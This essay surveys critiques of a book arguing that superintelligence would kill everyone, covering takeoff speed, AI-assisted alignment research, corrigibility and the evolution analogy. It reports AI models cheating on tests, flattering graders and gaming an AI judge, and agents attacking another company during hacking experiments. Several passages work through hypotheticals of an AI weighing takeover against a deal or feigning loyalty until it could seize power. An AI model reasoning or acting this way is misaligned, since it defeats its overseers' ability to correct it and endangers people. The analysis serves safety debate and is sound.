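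In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), a review for The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper says the book relies on two premises that it barely defends: that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. Against the first, she points out that training already makes models completely reliable at some things, such as adding 2 and 2, though she finished the book as unsure as before whether training could make an AI's wants safe. The arithmetic example is weak support, because nobody can yet check an AI's motives the way anyone can check a sum. Her objection to the second premise is stronger. Waiting would be reckless if a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she considers that possibility the least well-supported part of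 the book. She still concludes that no one should be building superintelligence.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the most precise account of the disagreement in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But the book often drops those conditions, and he sees two ways to justify that. The first is to argue that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like this one, either because it is coming very soon or because weaker AIs won't change much. He doesn't think the authors believe this. The second is to argue that even if the world is very different by then, with powerful AI in use for years and researchers who have long dealt with misbehaving AIs, none of this will help. Shlegeris thinks the authors do believe this, but that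 the book offers almost no defense of it.

His criticism does not refute the conditional thesis, but it does make it less alarming. A reader who fully accepts the thesis can still hope that techniques will be much better by the time anyone can build superintelligence.

### Learning from each generation

The hopeful argument starts from the expectation, which Barak shares, that each generation of models will resemble the last and that bad tendencies will show up while models are still weak. Developers can then look for the cause, change the training and test the result. Once they have a model they can trust, they can use it to examine the next one.

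MacAskill thinks the book skips the crucial period, when AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In his picture, people first align or control a system somewhat below human level. That system helps them do the same for a human-level system, and both systems then help with a stronger one. People therefore never have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves. He also thinks developers will know much more about what such systems are like by the time they build the first superintelligence.

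This depends on the speed of development as well as the size of the steps. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years of progress in one year. At that rate, what now takes a year would take 73 to 122 days. A safety team that needed six months to understand a model would still be studying it when its successor appeared. MacAskill also gives a 10% to 20% chance that the acceleration will be much greater. He therefore regards slowing this period down as a central task. But he has also leaned toward thinking that somewhat faster progress now would be mildly good, because society would take AI seriously earlier and a shortage of chips would limit how far AI could advance by improving its own software. He goes back and forth on this.

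Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, did more than anyone to popularize the expectation of gradual progress, or "soft takeoff". He has also compared training to selective breeding, in which people choose the traits they want. But he was never certain that progress would be gradual. According to Bensinger, in 2018 Christiano put the chance of a hard takeoff at 30%. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he did lose it. Going from 30% to 50% would mean treating the result as 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff is coming as if a soft one is. That may be too much weight for one result, since progress can be faster than someone expected and still be smooth. These statements and Shlegeris's review are no longer current, and both men made new statements in November 2026.

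### The general who gets one soldier a day

Bensinger's reply is the fullest answer to MacAskill from MIRI, though he wrote it mainly to express his own views. He doubts that progress will stay smooth until superintelligence, since trend lines in computing usually hold for a few years before different ones replace them. But in his main argument, he assumes MacAskill is right that progress will be smooth.

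He imagines someone who says that a general can never stage a coup because he gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, and every earlier test of the general's loyalty took place when a coup would have failed. The book's gap between before and after can therefore exist without any jump in ability.

Suppose the ruler can also read the general's mind, and sees him wondering whether a coup would work yet. The ruler could alter the general's mind until he stopped wondering. But the change has to hold once a coup would work, and the ruler can't test it under those conditions beforehand. AI is a harder case because the AI itself will have changed by then, as well as how much power it has.

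Bensinger adds that a smooth rise in ability needn't bring a smooth rise in power. For example, a party that gains two percentage points of the seats at each election may go from 47% to 49% and still be unable to pass any law alone, until the next election gives it 51% and a majority. He grants that a soft takeoff is the more hopeful case, but only as a 200-foot cliff is a more hopeful thing to drive off than a 2,000-foot one.

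The example of the general shows that gradual progress still leads to a first dangerous system, but not that the earlier tests are worthless. A ruler who has watched a general for thirty years, and has caught and studied several disloyal ones, knows a good deal about which generals to promote. Bensinger accepts something like this when he writes that work on today's AIs is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill answers that he can't see how anyone could be so sure it's insufficient, particularly if it includes help from nearly human-level AIs and the extra time people gain by controlling them. A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* similarly finds MIRI's case perhaps plausible without a sudden jump, but not certain.

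Bensinger asks how sure the other side is. The hopeful story needs several things to go right, and he thinks it would be hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them will. He compares the remaining risk to a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, which nobody would put their family on. MacAskill replies that the book claims more than a 10% chance of ruin. Both points are correct. A 10% risk would be an excellent reason to stop, but someone who puts the risk at 10% has rejected the book's thesis.

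Bensinger also asks people who expect alignment research to catch up what result would convince them that it wasn't working, and whether that result would come early enough for governments to act. MacAskill doesn't name one in his answer. This is a weakness, because a plan to learn from failures needs some way to recognize that the plan itself has failed.

### When partial alignment might be enough

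An AI's first chance to take over leads to disaster only if the AI takes it. MacAskill distinguishes imperfect alignment, where an AI's goals differ somewhat from what people want, from catastrophic misalignment, where it would try to disempower them. If the first AI able to take over is only imperfectly aligned, people may survive.

In *Max Harms's Shortform* (2025), Harms writes that this changed his mind. He had assumed that any flaw in the goals of a sufficiently powerful AI would be catastrophic. Then he thought of corrigibility, his own research subject. A corrigible AI wants its makers to be able to correct it, and a nearly corrigible one would probably let them repair its remaining flaws. If each round of repairs halved the remaining error, seven rounds would reduce a 10% error to less than 0.1%, whereas an AI that resisted repairs would keep the whole 10%.

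This concession from a MIRI researcher is important because it describes a condition under which gradual correction would work. Harms doubts that companies will meet the condition. He thinks a careful developer would choose a simple goal like corrigibility, train for it in many hostile environments, and start again from scratch if the AI failed in a new one, but he predicts that the company that builds the first human-level AI won't concentrate on this. Bensinger's objection is more basic. He argues that a growing AI keeps finding new options, and that its drives will diverge from human wishes somewhere, however robust its makers tried to make them. Corrigibility would help with this only if the AI's wish to be corrected survived the other changes.

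MacAskill suggests that humans could also survive an imperfect AI by paying it. His example is a superintelligence that wants only paperclips but is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed amount of resources to a gamble with the same average. It might rather earn a salary than try to seize the world and risk being shut off.

Harms works out what such a deal might look like when the prize is the stars. An AI could have a 70% chance of getting all of them by force, or a 99% chance of getting half by agreement. If it values every star equally, force is worth 70 and the deal 49.5, so it fights. Now suppose that extra stars matter less and less to it, so that the value of x percent of them is the natural logarithm of 1 + x:

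force: 0.70 × ln(101) = 3.23

deal: 0.99 × ln(51) = 3.89

This AI takes the deal, but force becomes the better choice again if it puts the chance that people will keep their side below about 82%. Harms argues more generally that working for humans is also risky for an AI, because they or a later AI might replace it. Bensinger says much the same, noting that people in group projects often take control because it is safer. Harms adds that people would have to know whether the AI was lying when it agreed, and that they can't yet read its mind well enough to tell.

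A researcher writing a paper on the subject with MacAskill accepts that risk aversion works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. He expects moderately powerful AIs to think this, and believes their work could help prevent extremely powerful misaligned ones from existing. This more modest use of the idea is much more plausible. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay by someone about to join Anthropic, reaches a similar view. It is more hopeful than the book that AIs with strange drives might decline to seize power, but it calls relying on this extremely dangerous and recommends that people who have to try it with early systems move on from it quickly.

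### Having AI do the alignment research

Most versions of the gradual plan therefore depend on getting useful research out of AIs that can't yet take over. Developers would run many copies of an AI, monitor them closely, and have them propose training methods, carry out experiments and look for flaws in one another's work. The copies can work day and night, so they might do years of research in months. People would then use the results to train a more capable and more trustworthy system, which would continue the research.

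The plan requires AI to spend some time at a useful but not overwhelming level. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who agrees with Collier that AI has not gone from village idiot to Einstein as quickly as Yudkowsky expected. Ladish infers that agents in that range might help with interpretability and alignment. Mowshowitz agrees that this is a major source of hope. He expects the period to last years, not decades, but thinks even months could be valuable if people used them well.

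A commenter on Shlegeris's review is more critical of the plan. He accepts the book's comparison of alignment to alchemy, so he sees the plan as going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. After some thought, he calls this only "moderately crazy".

Yudkowsky and Soares object that people can't check alignment work if they can't do it themselves. Some other work is easier to check than to do. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 is 8,633. A computer can likewise check a formal proof that no person could have found. The objection is that alignment has no comparable check. An AI might propose a method for keeping a superintelligence loyal, along with a long and persuasive argument that it will work. The direct test is to build the superintelligence. Otherwise, people have to judge the argument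 without understanding the subject well enough to do the work themselves.

The objection is strongest when the task is to develop a theory of how goals change as a mind grows, and weakest when it is to fix a fault that people can already measure. For example, people can count how often a model flatters its users before and after they try to reduce it. So the plan would do best on problems that show up in ordinary tests, but the book is mostly about problems that such tests miss.

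Bensinger thinks that people and AIs below superhuman level would make "basically" no progress on alignment during a race. He expects them to produce many shallow patches for particular misbehaviors and to mislead themselves about what they had achieved. He argues that an AI too dim to notice that its own deepest preferences conflict with human welfare is probably also too dim to do alignment research. Shlegeris objects that the book's brief discussion doesn't address the most thoughtful versions of the plan. He also admits that nobody had really published those versions at the time, so the omission is hard to fault.

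Any version of the plan needs someone who can tell good alignment ideas from bad ones before a decisive test is possible. AIs could produce the ideas and people could choose among them, but if good ideas are rare, people have to choose very accurately. Suppose AIs submit 100 proposals, of which 10 are sound. A judge who is right 80% of the time would accept 8 of the sound proposals and 18 of the unsound ones. A judge who is right 60% of the time would accept 6 sound proposals and 36 unsound ones. Experiments could then eliminate many of the unsound proposals, if their faults show up in a system weak enough to test safely.

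## The view that the extinction case is speculation

Other critics don't think Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that there is a danger of extinction. Most of these critics do worry about AI, but they object that the book offers stories and reasoning instead of evidence. Some add that talk of extinction helps the companies it is meant to warn about.

### A theory that fits everything

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the company Mechanize, make the most detailed complaint about evidence. They accept that nobody can produce an unfriendly superintelligence for inspection, but they think a theory of how training shapes AI should have consequences for today's AI. They argue that the book's theory would fit any behavior from today's models.

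The book's supplement presents six kinds of bad behavior by real models, such as cheating on coding tasks, as what the theory predicts. It also treats friendly behavior as weak evidence, because companies repeatedly trained the models to act friendly. Good behavior therefore hardly counts against the theory, even though bad behavior supports it. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be poisoned, but nobody should believe it without some specific sign of ill will. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee that language models would be so easy to make friendly, and afterward maintained that their theory had been compatible with this all along.

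This charge is partly right. If bad behavior by AI models is evidence for the theory, good behavior has to be evidence against it, though it can be weak evidence, as the supplement claims. Suppose someone thinks the theory is as likely to be true as false, and that testers have a 20% chance of catching a new model cheating if the theory is true and a 10% chance if the rival view is true. Catching the model would raise the theory's probability from 50% to 67%, while not catching it would lower the probability to 47%. Ten well-behaved models in a row would lower it to 24%, if each was a separate test. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the tests aren't separate, since every company trains its models to seem friendly.

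The cookie comparison is weaker because people have long experience of coworkers, who almost never poison anyone. A closer comparison is a salesperson on commission, whose friendliness reveals little about what they think of the customer but doesn't suggest that they want the customer dead. The argument about trained friendliness removes some reassuring evidence, but Yudkowsky and Soares still need other evidence that the underlying goals are dangerous.

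### What the theory predicts before the end

Four of the book's claims have consequences that people could observe in AI well short of superintelligence.

| Claim | What it makes likely | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress doesn't stop at the human level | AI passes the best people in one field after another | AI stays near the level of the best people for decades, despite heavy investment |
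| Wanting comes with competence | Models that can do longer tasks also work around more obstacles, including people | Models run year-long projects and remain passive tools |
| Training produces proxies | Models please their graders in ways their makers didn't want | Models keep to their makers' intentions in new situations, even where graders had rewarded something else |
| Nobody can read or write an AI's goals | Engineers suppress bad behavior, and it returns in other forms | Engineers find a goal in the weights, change it, and correctly predict what the model does next |

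MIRI gave rough dates for the first claim in August 2025. It wrote that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. In the board game Go, which MIRI cites as a precedent, AI took about a year to progress from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

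Barnett and colleagues go too far if they mean that the theory predicts nothing. Their complaint is stronger when the theory is compared with their own view. They also expect models to flatter people and to score well by unintended shortcuts, so seeing more of this wouldn't favor either side. The theory has had real tests against the view that AI would remain a narrow tool, but far fewer against the view that AI will become very powerful and stay under control.

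S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong who answered the Mechanize essay line by line, points out that no existing model could survive without people, so one that tried to destroy them would gain nothing. This explains why the theory doesn't predict attempts today. But it also means that part of the charge is right, because if AI won't try until it could succeed, the lack of attempts can't reassure anyone.

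Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people can test the final claim, that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, only once. Such a claim can still be reasonable. An engineer can know that a dam will break if the water rises another five meters, because people have tested concrete, measured water pressure and studied other dams that broke. When Szilard gave his warning in 1939, nobody had built an atomic bomb, but experiments had just detected the neutrons that make a chain reaction possible. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible risks from AI are those with direct precedents in existing systems. That standard would have led people in 1939 to dismiss the bomb. But Szilard had measurements of the process that would make the bomb work, and the book has no comparable measurements of how an AI's goals change as it becomes superintelligent.

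### The critics' own forecasts

Barnett and colleagues expect companies to keep making AI safer by releasing it, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. They cite OpenAI's models, which became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Anyone can check this forecast with each new generation, which is an advantage over the book. But people could test their larger conclusion, that the same process would keep a superintelligence safe, only by building one, and the same is true of the book's conclusion.

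They also argue that the bad behavior in the supplement's list is human rather than alien, since Hitler was human too. This explanation would fit almost any behavior, because people have been kind, servile, treacherous and murderous, and a model that learned from their writing could imitate any of it.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) forecasts that AI will not cause human extinction by 2030. If he is wrong, no one will be alive to record it. If he is right, that will refute people who expected extinction this decade, but not the book, because it gives no date.

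Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari lists this with Malthus's fears about population and the Y2K bug as predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong, but adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Y2K is a poor example, because programmers fixed much of the code in time. The nanotechnology forecast is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's predictions about timing, and some reason to distrust his confidence.

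### How near superintelligence is

Reviewers often merge three claims: that superintelligence is far off, that it wouldn't kill everyone, and that paying attention to it does harm. A person can hold any of these without the others. Marcus thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he doesn't expect them to wipe out humanity. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that trying to build it is already causing damage.

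Newport wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were "many, many key technical innovations away" from superintelligence, and that enlarging language models wouldn't be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea of self-improving AI as a trope from the 1960s.

The most striking evidence on the other side has since come from mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede recount the year's main results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. OpenAI released hundreds more results in October. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In the book, the fictional AI Sable can prove the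 hypothesis but keeps quiet about it.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified the proof, and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

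Skeptics acknowledge the achievement but question what follows from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the AI for months, and thinks the AI couldn't have succeeded alone. The astrophysicist Adam Frank makes a similar point about the earlier results in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), where he notes that people chose the problems and supplied the history of work on them. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, and that these proofs don't. Their objection matters for mathematics, but an AI can be very capable even if its proofs give people no insight.

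A better reason for doubt is that skill at proofs might not carry over to anything else. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complained that OpenAI had revealed so little about its methods and failure rate that outsiders couldn't tell whether the work was a step toward general intelligence or a clever use of Lean.

But AI also advanced outside mathematics. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), the engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

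In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison over the summer, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

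This record makes it very hard to argue that superintelligence is too remote to plan for, but it doesn't establish a date. A computer can check a proof or compare a rewritten program with the original, which makes such tasks unusually easy to train on, and much other mental work has no such check. The forecasting results are harder to explain this way, because forecasts require judgment about the world and can't be checked for weeks or months.

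Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that developers can definitely test, including making better AI. He compares the result to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, when weapons need about 90%. The comparison is more alarming than it may seem, because enriching natural uranium to 15%, with waste discarded at 0.3%, takes about 88% of the work of reaching 90%, though nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI.

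### How dangerous it would be

Alpöge wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and got one, but that doesn't show what the system that found it would do with more power. The record is relevant to the danger only indirectly. If training can improve whatever a computer can check, and no computer can check whether an AI's goals are good, then AI's abilities may grow faster than people's reasons to trust it.

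Marcus's objection would apply even if superintelligence arrived soon. He thinks the book has a lot going for it as science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he finds its account of how humanity would die unconvincing. Even a superintelligence with a motive to attack, he argues, would need some way to kill the entire species, and he thinks people who predict this know very little about how war works. His argument extends the doubts about factories and supply chains to warfare. It is strongest against the claim that everyone would die. If an AI killed a tenth of humanity, Marcus would be right to doubt extinction, but people who thought AI was safe would still be wrong, and Marcus isn't one of them. He summed up his advice as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, which introduced his review for the Times Literary Supplement.

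Jacob Aron of New Scientist called the argument fatally flawed and would rather people worked on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. That is sensible advice if the risk of extinction is tiny, but it isn't evidence that it is. Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the authors fail to make an evidence-based scientific case. That is a reason not to believe the book's conclusion, but someone who wants to build a superintelligence would also need a case that it would be safe.

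Becker discussed the book with the political scientist Dave Karpf in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Karpf's main complaint is that the book never properly defines intelligence. It describes intelligence as skill at prediction and steering but gives no scale for measuring it, so readers can't work out how much more skill an AI would need to defeat humanity.

### Whether the warnings do harm

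On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several critics replied that such warnings are good for business. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI attract press and impress investors, and that the companies themselves pose the greater threat, especially to the environment. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) holds that insiders who warn of extinction are presenting their own work as supremely important and worthy of unprecedented investment. Serazio's Fortune article, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), also treats the warnings as advertising for the technology's power.

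Fear of AI can help sell products and raise money. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* describes a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in various ways. The article also quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who argue in their book *The AI Con* that some people who sign warnings are sincere and others want money for their companies or research centers. One of their examples is Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive.

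The charge of insincerity fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, since they want governments to shut down the work that investors are paying for. Becker says they are not grifters. There is evidence of sincerity inside the companies too. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which would be an odd thing to say as marketing. A warning can also be true even if the people giving it profit from it.

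Becker and Marcus make the better argument that even sincere warnings can help the companies. Marcus believes the past decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that the technology is immensely powerful and put in billions more. That is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect, and AI's actual achievements also give investors a reason to invest.

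Newport argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race to superintelligence will care less about damage along the way. His example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during experiments aimed at a hacking test. Newport blames OpenAI for removing restrictions and containing the agents poorly. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, not extinction, but he still wants outsiders to intervene in how these companies work. His argument gives even people who think superintelligence is a fantasy a reason to slow the companies down.

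## Does evolution predict what AI training produces?

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers. If training works much as evolution did, an AI's goals will match its makers' intentions about as badly as human desires match the spreading of genes. The main question is how much we can infer about how gradient descent shapes an AI's goals from how natural selection shaped human desires.

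Evolution and AI training both make many small changes and keep those that improve a score. Most objections to the comparison concern what the changes act on and whether anyone supervises them.

### Upbringing instead of evolution

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who put the chance of doom at around 5%, answered Yudkowsky's version of the comparison between evolution and AI training two years before the book came out. Pope thinks it matches up the wrong things. Natural selection shapes the genome, which lays out a brain that can learn and the circuits that make certain experiences rewarding. The brain then learns for decades and stores the results in the connections between its neurons. In an AI, the training code corresponds to the genome, and the weights correspond to the connections. Gradient descent adjusts the weights directly. Natural selection never adjusted anyone's connections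 this way, because children don't inherit what their parents learned.

The genome, at 750 megabytes, is also far too small to specify those connections. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion of them, so even if the genome described nothing else, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 or so. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from this limit. They think it made real honesty a useful shortcut for evolution, and that this shortcut is less necessary for gradient descent.

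Prehistoric people also had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection had no such concept to attach a desire to. Pope compares instilling that desire to trying to land a plane at a particular airport solely by shaping its fuselage before takeoff. A language model, by contrast, has read enough to describe honesty or human welfare in detail before developers start rewarding its behavior. This reverses the order in the squirrel example, where the instinct to hoard came long before any brain that could represent winter. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who understand genetic fitness still don't pursue it. On Pope's account, that is because the understanding came after the reward circuits, whereas developers can keep training an AI that already understands what they want.

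Pope also rejects the idea that humanity left its training environment when modern life began. Each person alive today has a new brain that learned in the modern world, rather than one that learned on the savanna and then moved to a city. Two brains that learned from different experiences should differ more than a single brain does when its situation changes. An AI keeps its weights when it leaves the laboratory, so Pope expects its behavior to change less than human behavior has since prehistory.

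On this view, the better comparison is with what one person learns in a lifetime. Parents who reward honesty often raise children who stay honest even in situations their parents never imagined. But children are born with traits that help a lot, including a capacity for shame and affection and a strong interest in what other people think of them. The same praise would not make an animal without these traits honest. A neural network starts with random weights, and pretraining on human writing may give it some of these traits or only the ability to describe them.

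People also pick up proxies within a lifetime. A child whose parents pay for good grades may come to care about the grades rather than the subject. So the comparison with upbringing makes it plausible that training can get close to what the trainer wanted if the learner is enough like a human child, but it doesn't show that a language model is.

### Correcting a taste for ice cream

Pope explains the taste for ice cream the same way. Someone eats it, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the person becomes more likely to seek it out again. Natural selection couldn't act against this taste in prehistory because there was no ice cream, but developers who see a model doing something bad can stop rewarding that behavior.

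Natural selection might eventually reduce people's taste for ice cream, but it would be slow. Suppose 1% of people carry a gene that makes ice cream taste dull, and they have 1% more surviving children than everyone else. The gene would take about 460 generations, or more than 11,000 years, to reach half the population. A developer can change a reward and retrain the model far sooner.

Pope grants that it isn't easy to avoid rewarding bad behavior, since developers often train a second model to assign the rewards and don't know exactly what it favors. Developers also have to think of the right test. According to the supplement, beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced. Someone who tested beavers only on ordinary leaks would conclude that they want a watertight dam. Even a successful test can mislead developers, because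 penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat undetected, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

Pope's objection is a good one for faults that appear while people can still retrain the model. Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about faults that appear only once an AI is too powerful to retrain. How likely those faults are depends on how much of the AI's bad behavior would show up earlier, and the history of the human diet has no bearing on that.

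### Dogs and their breeders

Developers deliberately choose a model's training data and which tasks earn a reward, whereas natural selection has no intentions. Paul Christiano has compared AI training to selective breeding, and a writer on the forum LessWrong has applied his comparison to the book's argument, using dogs as the main example.

Dog breeders wanted animals that behaved well around humans, and they mostly got them. Dogs have a strong response of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces. They also have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and less of the stress hormone cortisol. The breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly those bred for aggression. Breeders never tried to make dogs spread their genes single-mindedly, and dogs fail by that standard as much as people do.

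Breeding also resembles AI training more closely than upbringing does in that breeders and developers choose what to reward, while a child's brain may reward lying or cruelty whatever the parents do. The LessWrong writer thinks gradient descent should work even better than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent calculates an improvement for every weight at every step. A language model can also represent the idea of a good companion, which nobody could have put into a wolf's genes.

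Yudkowsky and Soares answer that breeders have never bred an animal smarter than themselves. A dog can't work out what its breeder wants and fake it until it has had its puppies. The LessWrong writer accepts that superintelligent dogs might be dangerous too. They might fill the world with ideal owners, who would love them and play with them more than any human could, and neglect or even kill the humans. This resembles the version of the book's Mink story in which the chatbot prefers artificial partners. The writer hopes that someone breeding dogs for intelligence would have time to correct them along the way, which is again the argument for gradual development.

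The authors' reply is a strong reason not to treat dogs as evidence that a superintelligence would turn out well, but natural selection isn't much better as evidence that one would turn out badly. Natural selection has no goal and involves no one checking the results, so human evolution doesn't show what happens when a trainer tries to correct a smarter mind, for which there is no historical precedent.

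### Which goals training favors

Critics of the book's lottery comparison answer that training doesn't draw goals out of a hat.

Suppose a graph has points at (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Infinitely many curves pass through all three, and they can have any height when x is 4. Most people would still predict a height of 8, because they favor a straight line. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

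Pope thinks this bias is strong in neural networks. One example is a technique that trains a network of about 30 million weights by moving it in at most 40 directions, so training explores only a tiny part of the available space. Ordinary training is much less restricted, but Pope expects the same pattern there. Most large models also learn from largely the same human text, which narrows the results further.

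This answers the lottery comparison well, but it leaves open what the bias favors. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, a 2026 paper, argues mathematically that reinforcement learning should move from simple policies (rules for choosing actions) that do badly to complex ones that do well. An agent in a small grid world did develop this way, with sharp improvements as its policy became more complex. Its crude habits came first, a little like the squirrel's.

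An older experiment shows how such a habit can replace the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end. More varied training reduced the problem. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young tested agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents' behavior carried over to these environments.

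These agents were tiny and weren't trained on text, so they are weak evidence about which goals a language model learns easily. They do show that a bias toward simple or conspicuous goals need not favor the intended one. "Be honest" and "get a high score" are both simple goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives simplicity as one reason to take reward-seeking seriously, where a model reasons about how to score well and acts accordingly.

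Pope doesn't expect a system to want something merely because training scored it on that thing. Human brains become very good at predicting what the eyes are about to see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make the predictions easier. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training doesn't reliably produce the goal it scores, but they disagree with Pope about what it produces instead and how bad that would be.

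Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader claim than the evolution analogy. Their supplement presents the squirrel as only one example of how things could go wrong, and it predicts complications for any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology. Their argument requires only that trained goals be complicated and differ from the intended ones. The objections about genomes and breeders don't defeat this broader claim, but evolution also gives it less support. Someone who rejects the analogy needs another reason to expect trained goals to differ greatly from the intended ones, since a complicated goal can still be close to the intended one. The other reason Yudkowsky and Soares give is that the grades a model receives in training are consistent with more than one goal.

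### An honest model with fallible graders

Suppose a developer wants an honest model, and graders mark 1,000 of its answers. The graders know the truth on 950 of the questions. On the other 50, all about medicine, they believe popular myths and mark the truthful answer wrong. An honest model scores 950, and a model that tells the graders what they believe scores 1,000.

If training is like natural selection, it will strengthen whatever accompanied high marks, such as agreeing with the grader. If the developer later corrects the 50 grades, the model will stop repeating medical myths, but it will keep the drive to agree and will act on it on new subjects that people are wrong about.

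If training is like breeding or upbringing, the model will mainly learn to be honest, because it already understands honesty and 950 of the grades reward it. It will also pick up a bad habit about medicine, which the developer will notice and correct, as a breeder or parent would. The model's honesty will carry over to other subjects.

Under both comparisons, the model should repeat medical myths before the correction and stop afterward, so more medical questions can't show which comparison is right. A better test would use a subject absent from the training, such as law. Testers could tell the model that the grader holds a false belief about a legal question, then ask it that question. A model that had learned honesty would nearly always contradict the grader, while one that had learned to agree would usually repeat the mistake. The result would be most informative if the model had no sign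 that it was being tested.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a real problem of this kind. The company Reflection wanted its language model Beam to answer factual questions when it knew the answer and to decline when it didn't. At first, an AI judge graded its responses on five levels, giving the most credit to confident correct answers and the least to confident wrong ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit this.

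Reflection changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If Beam has a probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is p, so answering is better than declining only when p is above 0.5. Reflection also told the judge to penalize multiple answers and to count hedged ones as declining. During training, confident errors became rarer, while accuracy on questions Beam had known stayed about the same. Before this training, Beam at high reasoning effort gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions it had declined at low effort. Afterward, the figure was 12%.

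Both comparisons fit this case. Beam learned to exploit the judge's weakness, as expected from natural selection, and then its developers noticed and intervened, as a breeder would. They could correct Beam partly because they had looked up the right answers beforehand. The test questions were the same kind as the training questions, so the improvement doesn't show whether Beam would contradict a mistaken grader on an unfamiliar subject.

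### Measuring which traits spread

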